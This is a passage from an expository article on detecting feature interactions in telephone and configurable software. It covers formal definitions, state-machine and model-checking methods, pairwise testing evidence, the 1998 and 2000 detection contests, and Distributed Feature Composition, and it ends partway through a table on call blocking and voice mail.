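Checking features in pairs should find interactions between two features, but it could miss one that occurs only among three or more. For example, engineers might give each line two bridges so that call waiting and three-way calling no longer compete for one. Any two features could then have a bridge each, and they would run short only when a third feature needed one at the same time.

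Researchers have disagreed since a contest for detection tools in 2000 about whether there are "true" three-way interactions, which disappear if any of the three features is absent. Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini prove in *Optimizing Feature Interaction Detection* that there are none among features written as condition-action rules. They define two features as interacting if, in a state where both can act, one prevents the other from acting or the two possible orders lead to contradictory results.

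The proof considers three interacting features that can all act in the same state. If, in some order, one of them cannot act when its turn comes, a feature that acted earlier must have made its condition false, so those two interact. If all three can act in every order, two orders must lead to different results for some fact, such as whether a brake is on. One feature must then make this fact true and another must make it false, so those two interact even without the third.

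The paper's example is a metro train with three safety features. The first raises a fire alarm when it senses smoke. The second applies the emergency brake if the alarm goes off while the train is running. The third disables the emergency brake in tunnels, where a burning train should not stop. Smoke in a tunnel activates all three, but the conflict is between the two that control the brake.

This result is more useful for analysing descriptions than for testing equipment. An analyst can find the conflict by assuming the alarm is already on and considering only the two brake features. A tester who installed only those two features and released smoke in a tunnel would miss the conflict, because neither would raise the alarm.

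Fantechi and colleagues also accept that the proof does not cover competition for memory or processing time, where any two features may fit but three may not. The bridges are a similar case. The proof also does not cover errors in code that a program includes only if the customer has selected three particular features, although Fantechi and colleagues consider these ordinary coding errors that a tool could find by examining the full program.

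Kawauchi and Ohta (2004), in *An Algorithm for Detecting 3-Way Feature Interactions*, report 82 three-way interactions among 12 telephone services. Twelve services form 220 triples, so three-way interactions were not rare by their definition. This is consistent with the proof, because some or all of the 82 interactions could contain a conflict between two services, as the one on the train did.

### How many conditions it takes to trigger a failure

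Records of software failures give some idea of how much a pairwise check would miss. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system that manages scientific data and compared them with earlier studies. They counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two.

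The number of conditions needed to trigger a failure was low. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97 percent of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of documented failures, and none needed more than six. Pairwise testing was less effective on the software that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. It found more than 80 percent of some kinds of bugs in the planner, but only about half of those in the engine and interface. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) put the share of flaws that pairwise testing can detect at 50 to 97 percent across studies.

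If no failure needs more than a few conditions, testers can look for failures with far fewer tests. Twenty settings with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations, but Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that covers every pair of values in 180 tests. They estimate that covering every set of four values would take about 20,000. Kuhn did this work at NIST, the American standards institute, whose web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns that testing pairs is not enough. The page recommends covering combinations of four to six factors, but acknowledges that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

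These numbers do not apply directly to telephone features, because a condition is not the same as a feature. The clash on Nancy's line involves two features but at least four conditions: call waiting is on, forwarding on busy is on, the line is in use, and no call is already waiting. Tests that covered every pair of these conditions could still miss the clash. Telephone switches also run in real time and their behaviour depends on sequences of events, and Kuhn and colleagues caution that the approach may work less well for software with either property.

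Another weakness of failure reports is that they include only problems that someone noticed and described well enough to analyse. The 109 medical recalls came from a set of 342, and the other 233 lacked the necessary detail. Failures that need an unusual combination are probably harder to reproduce and explain, so they may be underrepresented in the reports.

*Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017) avoids this weakness and counts features instead of conditions. It describes tests of every possible configuration of JHipster, a tool for building web applications. Six interactions explained most of the failures, and the largest involved four features. This is better evidence about features than the recalls are, but it covers only one product and doesn't count outcomes that a customer would merely dislike as failures.

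Apel and colleagues looked for interactions in four much larger programs and found some among three or more features in every one. In Linux, they examined blocks of code that the program includes only when certain options are selected. At least one block depended on 34 options, though such a block is not necessarily faulty. They also counted actual faults in the GCC compiler and effects on speed in Apache, and few of either involved large combinations of features. They nevertheless doubt that checking pairs is enough, and they point out that developers of mature programs may already have fixed many interactions. *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (2019) presents a method for choosing which configurations to test first, and the method still uncovered 17 previously unknown bugs that each required a combination of many features.

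## How do design-time methods detect an interaction?

Engineers could not repeat every test each time a company added a feature, so researchers developed methods that look for interactions in descriptions of the features before anyone installs the features themselves. A program can do this only if someone has defined exactly what counts as an interaction. Calder and colleagues sort the formal methods into three groups, by whether they describe a feature's properties, its behaviour or both. Each group has its own definition of an interaction.

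### Three definitions

Methods in the first group describe features only by their properties, which are statements that should hold whenever a feature is in use. An analyst writes these statements in a formal logic, and two features interact if no system could satisfy all of them at once. On Nancy's line, call waiting requires John's call to wait at her telephone, and forwarding on busy requires the same call to go to her office. These requirements contradict each other once the analyst adds that a call cannot be in two places.

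*Feature Specification and Refinement with State Transition Diagrams* (2014) gives a related definition of interaction for software components. A refinement adds detail to a component's description while preserving everything the description already guaranteed. Two features interact if each can refine the component separately but no single refinement includes both. This definition covers only features that a developer could add independently of each other.

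Methods in the second group describe what the features do, usually as state machines, and search the combined behaviour for defects that would be suspicious in any system. These defects include deadlock, where each part waits for another and nothing further can happen; endless loops; states that the system can no longer reach; and undetermined choices, where the description allows two different next steps without a rule for choosing between them. If nobody has set an order for the two features on Nancy's line, John's call leads to an undetermined choice. The analyst has to separate such cases from customers' own choices, such as whether to answer a call.

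The third group uses both kinds of description. Calder and colleagues write its definition in symbols. There is an interaction if

F1 ⊨ φ1 and F2 ⊨ φ2, but not F1 ⊕ F2 ⊨ φ1 ∧ φ2

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and φ1 (the Greek letter phi) is the property that feature F1 should have. The symbol ⊕ stands for composition, like Zave's plus sign, and ∧ means "and". Each F includes the basic call, because a feature cannot run without it. In words, each feature has its own property when it runs alone, but their combination lacks at least one of the two properties.

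### A blocked number reached through a third person

In an example from Calder and colleagues, A has a screening feature that blocks outgoing calls to certain numbers, including C's. B forwards calls to C when busy. A calls B while B is on the phone.

The two features have these properties:

- Screening (φ1): no call from A ever reaches C.
- Forwarding (φ2): whenever A calls B and B's line is busy, A's call reaches C.

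Temporal logic is a logic for statements about what is true at different times. In one common version, the properties are

φ1 = □ ¬reaches(A, C)

φ2 = □ ((calls(A, B) ∧ busy(B)) → ◇ reaches(A, C))

The box □ means "at every moment", and the diamond ◇ means "now or at some later moment". The sign ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if ... then". The expression reaches(A, C) is true when the network presents a call from A at C's telephone. To keep φ2 short, we assume that C's line is free and that A does not hang up.

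The table follows the call through the states that Braithwaite and Atlee use for the basic call.

| Step | A's side | B's side | C's side | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysing information | Idle | Idle | Screening looks for B's number on A's list and does not find it |
| 2 | Selecting route | Idle | Idle | Screening has finished its work and switches off |
| 3 | Sending call | Hunting facility | Idle | The switch finds that B's line is busy |
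| 4 | Sending call | About to enter "exception" | Idle | Forwarding takes over and starts a second call, from B to C |
| 5 | Sending call | Forwarding in control | Hunting facility | The switch finds C's line free and must either present the call or refuse it |

One of the two properties must fail at step 5, and the composition rule can only determine which. If the switch presents the call to C, reaches(A, C) becomes true and φ1 fails. If the switch refuses, the call never reaches C, and φ2 fails because A called B while B's line was busy.

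Each feature satisfies its own property when it runs alone. With only screening, B's side enters "exception" at step 4, A hears the busy tone, and φ1 holds. With only forwarding, C's telephone rings and φ2 holds. The example therefore meets the third definition.

This example does not quite meet the first definition. φ2 requires every call from A to a busy B to eventually reach C, and φ1 requires that no call from A ever reach C. Both can hold if A never calls B while B's line is busy, so they contradict each other only when the analyst adds that such a call is possible. A method that uses only properties therefore also needs basic facts about how telephones work, and it can miss an interaction if one of those facts is absent. In the third definition, the model of the basic call supplies these facts.

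### Generic defects and listed properties

A search for only generic defects would miss this interaction. If the switch presents the call, nothing gets stuck or loops, and C's telephone rings as it would for any call. The program can find a fault only if someone has written down that A's calls must not reach C.

A list of properties covers only the failures somebody thought of. Calder and colleagues suggest that methods based on behaviour alone may be better at finding unpredicted interactions because they use generic criteria. A program can recognise a deadlock without knowing what any of the features are for. If Nancy and Greg forward their calls to each other, for example, a search for loops will find the problem even if nobody anticipated it.

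What a program finds still depends on which generic defects it looks for. Giving forwarding priority over call waiting on Nancy's line removes the undetermined choice, but call waiting can then never operate. A program that looked only for undetermined choices would miss this, while one that also looked for unreachable states would report it. Combining generic checks with a list of properties therefore seems better than relying on either alone. Au and Atlee planned to do this, with tests for several generic problems and another for broken assumptions.

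### Filtering

Analyzing every combination of features in detail takes a lot of work, so many researchers proposed a quick first pass to discard combinations that were unlikely to interact. P509, a European project that ran from 1995 to 1997 with partners including Deutsche Telekom and France Telecom, made this filtering a separate stage. Analysts would prepare descriptions of the features, filter the combinations, examine the remaining ones in detail and then look for solutions.

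In *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, Kolberg and Magill (2002) developed a filter that needs only one line of information about each feature. The line contains a "connection equation", which gives the connection the caller originally wanted, followed by the one that results when the feature acts. It also names the "triggering party", the person whose feature it is.

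| Feature | Triggering party | Connection equation |
|---|---|---|
| Call forwarding on busy | B | (A, B) → (A, C) |
| Screening of outgoing calls | A | (A, B) → (A, treatment) |
| Call waiting | B | (A, B) → (A, B) |
| Automatic ringback | B | (A, B) → (B, A) |

A "treatment" is a tone or recorded announcement. Automatic ringback returns a call that arrived while the subscriber was busy, so its equation swaps the caller and the person called.

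The program compares two equations at a time and tries the people in different roles. Three people and a treatment can exchange roles in 4! = 24 ways, although the program skips some that make no sense. One exchange puts C in B's place in the screening equation, which becomes (A, C) → (A, treatment). Forwarding now produces the connection (A, C), which screening blocks. One of the program's six rules flags this pattern, in which one person's feature diverts a call and another person's feature sends the diverted call to a treatment.

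Another rule flags two features that belong to the same person and start from the same connection. Call waiting and forwarding on busy fit this rule, because both act on (A, B) and belong to B. A third rule finds diversions that undo each other, such as mutual forwarding. The remaining three rules cover features that return a call to the person who made it.

Kolberg and Magill tested the filter on twelve features, which form 66 pairs. With the different roles, these pairs produced 1,026 arrangements. The program flagged 95 of them, so engineers would have needed to study fewer than 10 percent in detail. Kolberg and Magill found no interactions among the arrangements the program discarded.

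The filter works quickly because the equations omit so much, but the omissions also cause false alarms. The equations do not include the contents of screening lists, so the program treats screening as blocking every number. It flags B's forwarding to C even when C is not on A's list. The equations also leave out time, so call waiting and automatic callback have the same equation, even though call waiting accepts a call immediately and automatic callback tries again after the line becomes free.

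Some alarms are false only for certain customers. Suppose B forwards a call from A to C, and C's automatic ringback later calls A. The call will be puzzling if A does not know C, but A may have been waiting for it if C is B's secretary. Connection equations cannot distinguish these cases, so Kolberg and Magill leave them to the detailed analysis.

The omissions can also hide interactions. An equation describes who is connected to whom, so it cannot represent the conflict over whether Nancy's telephone displays Greg's number. The filter excludes three-way calling, which sets up more than one connection, and it examines features only in pairs. Kolberg and Magill argue that practically all low-level problems also appear at the user level. That may be true, but some affect what users see or pay without changing whom they reach.

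False alarms matter less than missed interactions at this stage, because engineers will analyse the flagged combinations by hand but won't look again at the discarded ones. *Formal criteria for feature interactions in telecommunications systems* describes a check designed for this purpose, in which a program looks for a condition that is necessary for an interaction but not sufficient. Every interaction that fits the formal definition must meet the condition, but some harmless combinations may meet it too.

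### Composing state machines and testing every state

Atlee's group at the University of Waterloo used the much more detailed tables of states and events that Braithwaite and Atlee designed. Their method combines the machines for two features and the basic call into one composite machine. Each state of the composite records what every part is doing at a given moment. The method tests every reachable state, meaning every state that some sequence of events can lead to.

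The search starts on the caller's side, and the called side begins when the caller's side sends a call request. When an event activates a feature, the program adds the feature to the relevant person's stack. If two events could happen in either order, the program follows one order to the end, then returns to the point where they diverge and follows the other. It stops when both features have switched off. A customer could switch between two callers any number of times, so the program follows each cycle only once. Braithwaite and Atlee had not found a feature whose behaviour depended on the number of repetitions.

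Each search covers one arrangement of the features. If two features can each act on incoming and outgoing calls, there are four arrangements with both features on one person's line and two with them on different people's lines, and the program has to search all six. A feature that starts an additional call creates further arrangements.

In each reachable state, the program applies four tests:

- It checks whether two features on one line are ready to act on the same signal, such as a flash.
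- It counts how many features are using a limited piece of equipment, such as the bridge.
- It checks whether a feature is about to use data that another feature has altered. To make this possible, the notation marks every altered item.
- It checks whether the features have broken a requirement that one of them recorded earlier in the call.

The last test finds the interaction between screening and forwarding. When screening allows A's call to B, it records OCS(B), which means that B's number has passed the check. ("OCS" stands for originating call screening.) Screening also records a requirement:

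connect(A, X) → OCS(X)

This means that if a call connects A to anyone, that person's number must have passed the check. The requirement applies until the call ends. When forwarding joins the two parts of the call, it records connect(A, C). The program finds no record of OCS(C) and reports an interaction. Screening had switched off several steps earlier, so a program that compared only the active features would have missed the interaction.

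The definition of "connect" also matters. Au and Atlee point out that the network makes one physical connection from A to B and another from B to the forbidden number. Neither breaks the screening rule. Their version therefore also records a "logical" connection between the two people who end up talking, and applies the rule to that connection.

Testing states produces fewer false alarms than comparing the tables directly. Two features that both respond to a flash conflict over it only if both are waiting for one at the same time. The results are still only as realistic as the model. Braithwaite and Atlee describe a state in which call waiting and three-way calling both wait for a flash, but they note that a real customer could never reach it, because each feature needs a bridge and the line has only one.

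Other false alarms come from how the model treats time. After the person who was called hangs up, the switch waits briefly in case they pick up the telephone again. The model includes the end of this wait as an event but doesn't specify how long the wait lasts. The search therefore includes sequences in which other features take far more steps than the wait would allow. A program may also report a state as unreachable when the composite machine only passes through it on the way to another.

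The same simplification makes the method miss interactions. Suppose A calls B, finds the line busy and activates automatic callback. When B hangs up, automatic callback tries to connect A to B. If B uses automatic recall at that moment to return A's call, each feature finds the other line busy. Both people can try again, with the same result. This interaction depends on two events happening at nearly the same time, so Au and Atlee's program could not find it.

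Some features could not be expressed in the notation. The calling card service that uses "#" to start another call has to send the caller's side from an active conversation back to collecting digits. The basic call has no such transition, and Au and Atlee's model does not allow a feature to create one. The method therefore could not detect the clash over the "#" button. It also could not detect interactions with billing, which the group had not tried to model.

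### The explosion in the number of states

If one machine has m states and another has n, their composite can have up to m × n states. Call waiting has six states on each call. Ten machines of that size could have 6¹⁰ combined states, or more than 60 million, although most may be unreachable. This growth, called state explosion, limits every method that searches the whole behaviour of a system.

Braithwaite and Atlee expected the problem to be manageable because most features have few states and move through them in step with the basic call, which removes many combinations. But Au and Atlee later found that features with little connection to each other could produce very large machines. When they modelled a group of calls, the composite had 200 transitions with only three-way calling and 1,000 with only call waiting. It had more than 5,000 with three-way calling on one person's line and call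 waiting on another's, because almost any step of one feature could happen before or after any step of the other.

Many of those orders lead to the same result. Au and Atlee suggested partial-order reduction, which examines only one order when the order cannot affect the result. The search then covers fewer sequences without missing any interactions, provided that the program correctly identifies which steps are independent.

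### Model checking

Atlee's group wrote its own programs, but other researchers used general-purpose tools called model checkers. A model checker takes a property and a model of a system, and searches the model's possible behaviour for a sequence of events that violates the property. It displays any such sequence it finds as a counterexample. Adekunle and Schneider used this approach in *Detecting Feature Interactions in the Terrestrial Trunked Radio (TETRA) Network*. They described the radio network and its features in Promela, a modelling language, and wrote the requirements in temporal logic.

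To check screening and forwarding, an analyst would first test each feature alone against its own property, then combine the features and test the result against both properties. If the model let forwarded calls through, the checker would report a violation of φ1 and show the steps from A's call to C's ringing telephone. An engineer could then follow those steps and decide whether they could happen on a real switch.

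The preliminary tests expose badly written properties. For example, without the assumption that C's line is free, forwarding violates φ2 even when it runs alone. An analyst who skipped this test might blame screening for a failure it didn't cause. According to Calder and colleagues, many researchers who used formal methods reported that doing so forced them to clarify ambiguous aspects of features.

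Calder and Miller, in *Feature interaction detection by pairwise analysis of LTL properties*, used Promela and temporal logic to check a basic call service with several features. They ran into two kinds of explosion. The number of states grew quickly, and so did the number of separate cases to check, because each property had to hold for different combinations of features and people. They reduced the work in several ways:

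- They made the models smaller before checking them.
- They used symmetry, which lets a result for one set of people apply to others in the same roles. If A, B and C are interchangeable, there is no need to repeat the check with their names exchanged.
- They used bisimulation, a form of equivalence in which two models can match each other's steps. A result for one model then holds for the other.
- They wrote scripts to run the remaining checks automatically.

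Such complete searches were rare. Calder and colleagues list ten methods that use both properties and behaviour, but describe only one as full model checking. Others relied on simulation, random tests or a restricted search. These methods can find interactions, but if they find none, an interaction may remain in the part of the model they did not examine.

Even a complete search cannot detect violations of a property that nobody wrote, and its result applies to the model, which may differ from the software on the switch. Calder (1998), in *What Use are Formal Design and Analysis Methods to Telecommunications Services?*, warned that the gap between what services were specified to do and what they actually did could be large. Where specifications were missing, analysts had to reconstruct a feature's behaviour by observing it. Calder also noted that most formal analyses could consider features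 only in pairs.

Later researchers tried to check many combinations of features at once. *Feature-Aware Verification* (2011) presents a method in which developers write each feature's properties in a separate unit alongside its code. The method also uses "variability encoding", which turns the choice of features into variables within one program, so a standard model checker can explore the different choices together instead of checking each product separately.

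### Descriptions with too little or too much detail

The accuracy of all these methods depends on what the analyst includes in the descriptions. A description of call waiting has to cover John's new call to Nancy, but it should also state that her conversation with Greg continues. If it omits Greg's call, nothing in the description rules out sequences in which John's call disconnects Greg, so a program may include those sequences in its analysis and report failures that no real switch would produce.

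The frame problem is the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. An analyst could try to solve it by adding "and nothing else changes" to every description. This works for one feature but can create contradictions between two. Suppose that call waiting changes only what a caller hears and number delivery changes only what Nancy's telephone displays. If each description rules out all other changes, no system can satisfy both, and a program would report an interaction between features that work well together.

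More detail may introduce different false alarms. Suppose a description of call forwarding specifies an exact sequence of internal signals. Another feature could add a signal to the sequence without affecting anyone's call, and a program would still report a violation. Calder and colleagues call this problem "over-implementation". Au and Atlee worried that their own descriptions of what features should do contained too many decisions about how to build them.

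Even a detailed description can leave out which signals a feature should ignore. Au and Atlee had to add six transitions to their table for call forwarding so that it would ignore subscriber signals it was not supposed to accept. They found this cumbersome and wanted a way to list the prohibited signals for each state. Calder thought the right level of detail was very hard to find, and warned that a poor choice could make the whole analysis useless.

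### Hall's foreground and background

New features nearly always change the basic call, which is another source of false alarms. Suppose a screening feature blocks calls from a list of numbers. A complete model of the feature must also cover callers who are not on the list, who get the basic call and hear a busy tone if the line is busy. If the subscriber adds call waiting, those callers hear ringing instead. A program that compared the models could report that call waiting had broken screening, even though screening still blocks every number on its list.

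In 1998 Robert Hall proposed a way to avoid such reports by dividing the behaviour in each model into foreground and background. The foreground is what the feature is meant to add or change, and the background is the other behaviour the model needs to be complete. In the screening example, blocking the listed callers is foreground, while playing the busy tone to everyone else is background. Call waiting's ringing tone is foreground, because the feature exists to provide it.

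The conflict is therefore between the background of one feature and the foreground of another. Calder and colleagues report that Hall could rule out many spurious interactions by recognising this pattern. His method also allowed new features to change the basic service, which ordinary logical methods handled badly. The program should still report a conflict between two foregrounds, such as the one on Nancy's line, where call waiting and forwarding on busy are both meant to determine what happens to John's call.

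The method also needs an analyst to specify which behaviour belongs in the foreground, and a mistake could hide a real interaction. Automatic callback, for example, depends on the busy signal from the basic call. If the analyst puts that signal in the background of the callback model, the program could classify callback's conflict with call waiting as spurious, even though Greg would still be unable to request a callback.

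## How well did the detection methods work?

By the late 1990s, researchers had enough detection methods to compare. The Bellcore benchmark supplied a fixed set of examples, and contests in 1998 and 2000 gave several teams the same features to analyse. Tests on software that a company intended to sell were much rarer.

### A score on the Bellcore benchmark

In 1997 Au and Atlee tested their own method on the benchmark's 23 interactions. The method combines state machines and checks every reachable state. They could describe 15 of the benchmark's 19 features, but only one of its six services, plain telephone service. Their program detected 11 of the 23 interactions, or 48 percent.

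| Result | Number | What the interactions involved |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 11 | Six changes of control, three cases of unreachable states, one of altered data, one of competition for a bridge |
| Expected later | 4 | Outgoing call screening, combined with forwarding, an operator's transfer or distinctive ringing |
| Outside the model | 7 | Billing, calls from hotel rooms, calling cards and other services that the notation did not cover |
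| Missed | 1 | Automatic callback and automatic recall, when both act at the same moment |

The 12 interactions that the program did not detect depend on information that it could not yet use. Four involve a screening feature and depend on its record of which numbers it has checked. The test that uses this record was unfinished in 1997. Another interaction depends on exact timing, and the other seven depend on parts of the telephone system beyond the basic call. Au and Atlee doubted that adding descriptions of those parts would be enough to detect many of the seven.

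Excluding the seven interactions, the program found 11 of 16, and the unfinished test should have raised this to 15. This score is a fair measure of the method because Au and Atlee set out to cover only customers' features on a switch. The lower score, which includes the seven, matters more to a telephone company because its customers also receive bills and call from hotels.

The benchmark contains no harmless combinations, so this kind of score cannot measure how many false alarms a method raises. Its examples had also been in print for several years, so researchers could check that a method found known interactions but learned little about how it would perform on unfamiliar features.

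### The 1998 contest

The first contest came closer to testing that. According to *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000), the organisers published ten features on 15 February 1998 and gave contestants five months to analyse them, then released two more with a deadline about two weeks later. Six contestants submitted entries. *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000) explains that they had to use automated tools and look for interactions between pairs of features in the features' requirements.

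Each contestant received the same model of a network and, for each feature, a diagram of events and a short description in English. The contest committee defined which interactions it considered valid.

The winning team came from Grenoble and relied on random testing (du Bousquet, 1999, *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking*). The team wrote an executable model of a network with four users. A tool called Lutess made these users lift their receivers, dial, flash and hang up at random, within realistic limits such as never hanging up twice without lifting the receiver in between. A second program checked the results and reported any violation of the properties the team had written for the features. The team tested 78 configurations of one or two features, with about a million test cases for each.

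Lutess found 83 interactions. The committee considered 14 of them invalid, and the team missed 19 that the committee considered valid. If the other 69 that Lutess found were all valid, it found 69 of 88 valid interactions, or 78 percent. Du Bousquet also says that three quarters of the 83 were valid. That doesn't quite match the 14 rejections, but it would lower the detection rate by only a point or two.

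Most of the invalid interactions came from how the team interpreted the English descriptions. For example, the Teen Line feature blocks outgoing calls during homework hours unless someone enters a code. The team inferred that the subscriber should not pay for any calls during those hours unless someone had entered it. Call forwarding violates this rule because the subscriber pays extra for forwarded calls, but the committee did not consider the rule a requirement of Teen Line.

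The team missed valid interactions because it had not written the properties that would have revealed them. For most of the features, hanging up ends the call, but with call waiting the call can continue because another caller may still be on hold. The descriptions never stated when a call ends, so the team had no property about it.

The number of interactions also depended on how the team combined the features. Suppose Nancy has calling number delivery and forwards her calls to Greg. When John calls Nancy, Greg's telephone rings. The team tried two composition rules:

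- If forwarding has priority, it hides the output of number delivery, and Nancy's display stays blank.
- If the model merges the outputs of both features, John's number appears on Nancy's display, although his call has gone to Greg.

Lutess could report the stray number only under the second rule. Du Bousquet considered merging more effective because it revealed more interactions. But a switch that gave forwarding priority would never display the number, so some of the extra interactions might not occur on a particular switch.

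The team later used a model checker called Lesar to analyse 12 pairs of features in which Lutess had found 12 interactions. Lesar found six of them. The other six were in four pairs on which it ran out of memory or time. On the simplest pairs, though, it proved that the properties held whichever users had the features, which random testing could not do.

The model checker Lesar once proved a false property because the team's description of the users excluded too many of their possible actions. Du Bousquet concluded that testing was better suited to feature interactions than model checking. The team's computer had only 128 megabytes of memory, so the comparison is weak evidence about what model checkers could do on later machines.

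### The 2000 contest

The second contest had almost the same format. The organisers of the sixth workshop, FIW'00, released ten features in August 1999 and gave contestants about five months. They then added two more, call transfer and group ringing, and allowed two weeks. Contestants could also look for interactions among three features, which led to the dispute about whether "true" three-way interactions exist.

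The judges scored each tool by how many of the features its language could describe and how many valid interactions it found. Neither criterion penalised false alarms, so a tool could do well while producing many doubtful reports that an engineer would have to check by hand.

Kolberg, Magill and colleagues (2000) summarised the entries in *Results of the Second Feature Interaction Contest (Analysis)*. Calder and three colleagues later wrote in a review that approaches in the two contests had found unexpected interactions. Three of the four had been on the committee for the second contest, so they knew the entries well but were not independent judges of its success.

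The contests provide better evidence than the benchmark, because the teams had to analyse a new set of features without a published list of answers. But the teams still worked from descriptions that the organisers had prepared. Most would have found a commercial switch harder to analyse, because its documentation might be missing or wrong.

### PathStar

The main industrial test was on Lucent's PathStar access server, which handled telephone calls. Holzmann and Smith used the model checker SPIN to verify a significant part of its call-processing code. *Automating Software Feature Verification* (2000) describes FeaVer, the system they used.

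FeaVer kept a database of feature requirements and the results of the latest checks. An engineer could start a new check from a web browser and leave it running in the background. If the software violated a requirement, FeaVer showed how, either as a sequence of messages or as a step-by-step trace through the source code.

FeaVer extracted its models mechanically from the source code. Calder had warned in 1998 that a formal analysis might describe a service quite different from the one customers used, and mechanical extraction reduced that risk. Engineers could also repeat the checks when the software changed.

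People still had to write the requirements. Lucent also had access to the source code, which telephone companies often lacked for services they bought from other suppliers. PathStar is therefore good evidence that model checking could work on commercial telephone software, but only for a manufacturer that controlled the code.

### The verdict of Calder and colleagues

Calder and colleagues treat PathStar as an exception in their review. They found that most case studies of formal methods included very few experiments and used interactions researchers already knew about. The evidence for software engineering methods was also limited. Of the 18 approaches in their table, four had industrial-scale results, nine had case studies and five had no experimental results.

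They thought it too simple to conclude that the problem remained unsolved and the field had failed. Formal methods had not produced a clear solution, but they had greatly improved researchers' understanding of the problem, especially by showing that adding features is non-monotonic. The research had also produced new tools and notations. The telecommunications industry had encouraged the use of formal methods, which was unusual outside safety-critical industries.

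Tests on known interactions can expose a poor method, but they cannot show that a good one will find new interactions, particularly if its designers already knew the interactions when they chose what to check. Some results were more encouraging. Au and Atlee mention that researchers at BT Laboratories simulated combinations of features and found interactions that nobody had known about. However, the researchers apparently had to inspect the simulations by hand, so their success was partly due to their judgement.

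Calder and colleagues observe that filtering had become the preferred framework in software engineering, and that many researchers accepted automated methods only as a guide to thorough manual analysis. By that standard, a tool could be useful even if it missed some interactions and raised false alarms, as long as engineers did not treat its results as a complete list.

### Did companies have better methods that they kept secret?

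Calder and colleagues assumed that industry had adopted some of the research, but they found it hard to judge how much influence it had, because competition made companies reluctant to discuss their methods. Bellcore provides some evidence that companies had unpublished methods. It described its process for developing services in some detail, but it used a proprietary method and tools for the step that analysed interactions.

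Because companies were secretive, the lack of published industrial results is weaker evidence that the methods failed, but the secrecy isn't evidence that the methods worked. A company that published nothing might have had an effective tool, or it might equally have had nothing better than manual comparison and testing.

Gorse, Logrippo and Sincennes worked with the manufacturer Mitel on an experimental design for Internet telephony. In *Formal detection of feature interactions with logic programming and LOTOS* (2005), they write that industrial methods relied first on designers' experience and skill, and also on very extensive testing of prototypes. They wanted to make this process more efficient.

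Gorse and colleagues described nine features as logical rules and used a program to look for contradictions. The program flagged 43 possible conflicts. Only five involved features that belonged to different people and responded to the same event, a type of conflict the researchers considered much more complex than most of the others.

The researchers could then test six of the features, because these already had a detailed specification. They found no real interactions among the six, and concluded that Mitel's designers had known about the potential conflicts and avoided them. For example, the program had flagged the case of a subscriber who forwards all calls to one number and busy calls to another. In the detailed specification, forwarding all calls always takes priority. The designers still had to decide whether they wanted that result, since it makes forwarding busy calls useless.

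These results support the claim that experienced designers could handle familiar features without a formal tool. They are less informative about the filter, which identified choices the designers had to make, but only after they had made them. The filter might have saved more work if the designers had used it earlier, as Gorse and colleagues intended. Mitel was interested enough to apply for a patent. The study did not test whether the designers would have done as well with unfamiliar features from other companies.

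### Later research and the surviving lists of pairs

Researchers gradually applied the methods to other kinds of software. The title of the workshop proceedings referred to "telecommunications networks" in 1997 and included "software systems" by 2000. Apel, Speidel and colleagues (2011) studied software product lines, families of programs that developers build by selecting from a common set of features. They used feature-aware verification to detect interactions automatically in an email system. In July 2014 Atlee co-organised a week-long seminar on "Feature Interactions: The Next Generation" at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science.

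Telephone suppliers still documented interactions pair by pair. Clearspan's *Service Interaction Guide* (2018), for a business telephone system, has a chapter on each of 93 services, which form 4,278 pairs. The guide describes each interaction in the chapters on both services and leaves out pairs that have no specific interaction.

A few general rules simplify the work. Services that redirect calls, such as call forwarding and voice mail, usually take precedence over others. But many pairs of services need their own entries. Advice of charge, for example, shows callers what their calls cost. If the person called forwards the call, the service keeps using the original tariff, even if the network sends a new one for the forwarded part.

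Clearspan first issued the guide in 2011 and revised it several times. The 2018 edition added new interactions to the chapters on existing services, so the list was still growing after more than six years. The 93 services also form 129,766 groups of three, but the guide covers only interactions between two services. Customers have to ask Clearspan's support staff for descriptions of interactions among three or more.

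## Can interactions be prevented by design or resolved during a call?

An engineer who finds an interaction still has to decide how the system should handle it, and a guide like Clearspan's records those decisions one pair of features at a time. Some researchers tried to settle many interactions at once by changing how features connect to one another. Others wanted a program to detect and resolve interactions during the call.

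### Features as boxes in a chain

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave conceived a design called Distributed Feature Composition (DFC) in December 1996, according to *Distributed Feature Composition*, a project history on Zave's website. In DFC, each feature is a separate program called a box, and a call is a chain of boxes with a telephone at each end. *Experience with Component-Based Development of a Telecommunication Service*, by Bond, Cheung and colleagues, describes the links between boxes as "little telephone calls".

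When Greg calls Nancy, the system builds the chain as follows:

1. Greg's telephone sends a request that contains his address and Nancy's.
2. A program called the router looks up Greg's features for outgoing calls and sends the request through them one at a time.
3. The router does the same with Nancy's features for incoming calls.
4. The request reaches Nancy's telephone, which rings.

If one of Nancy's boxes changes the call's destination address, as call forwarding does, the router skips her remaining boxes and continues with the features of the new address.

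A box receives only the signals that pass through it and has no information about the other boxes. When its feature has nothing to do, it passes every signal on unchanged. Developers can therefore add or remove a box without editing the others. The order of the boxes matters because each one can change or stop a signal before the next one receives it. Lesaint, Mehta and colleagues (2014), in *Developing Approaches for Solving a Telecommunications Feature Subscription Problem*, give the example of do-not-disturb and a call log. If do-not-disturb comes first, it stops the call before the log can record it. If the log comes first, both features work.

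Signals travel in both directions along the chain. *Ordering Features by Category* (Zimmer and Atlee, 2012) explains that the boxes nearest the network have priority in handling signals from the other person, while those nearest the subscriber have priority in handling the subscriber's signals. A request to call Nancy passes through her boxes in one order, and a busy signal from her telephone passes through them in the reverse order.

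### Call blocking and voice mail in both orders

In Zave's example, an unwelcome caller hears ringing although no telephone rings. If Nancy has both call blocking and voice mail, the order of the boxes determines whether that caller can still leave a message.

| Caller | Voice mail, then blocking | Blocking, then voice mail |
|---|---|---|
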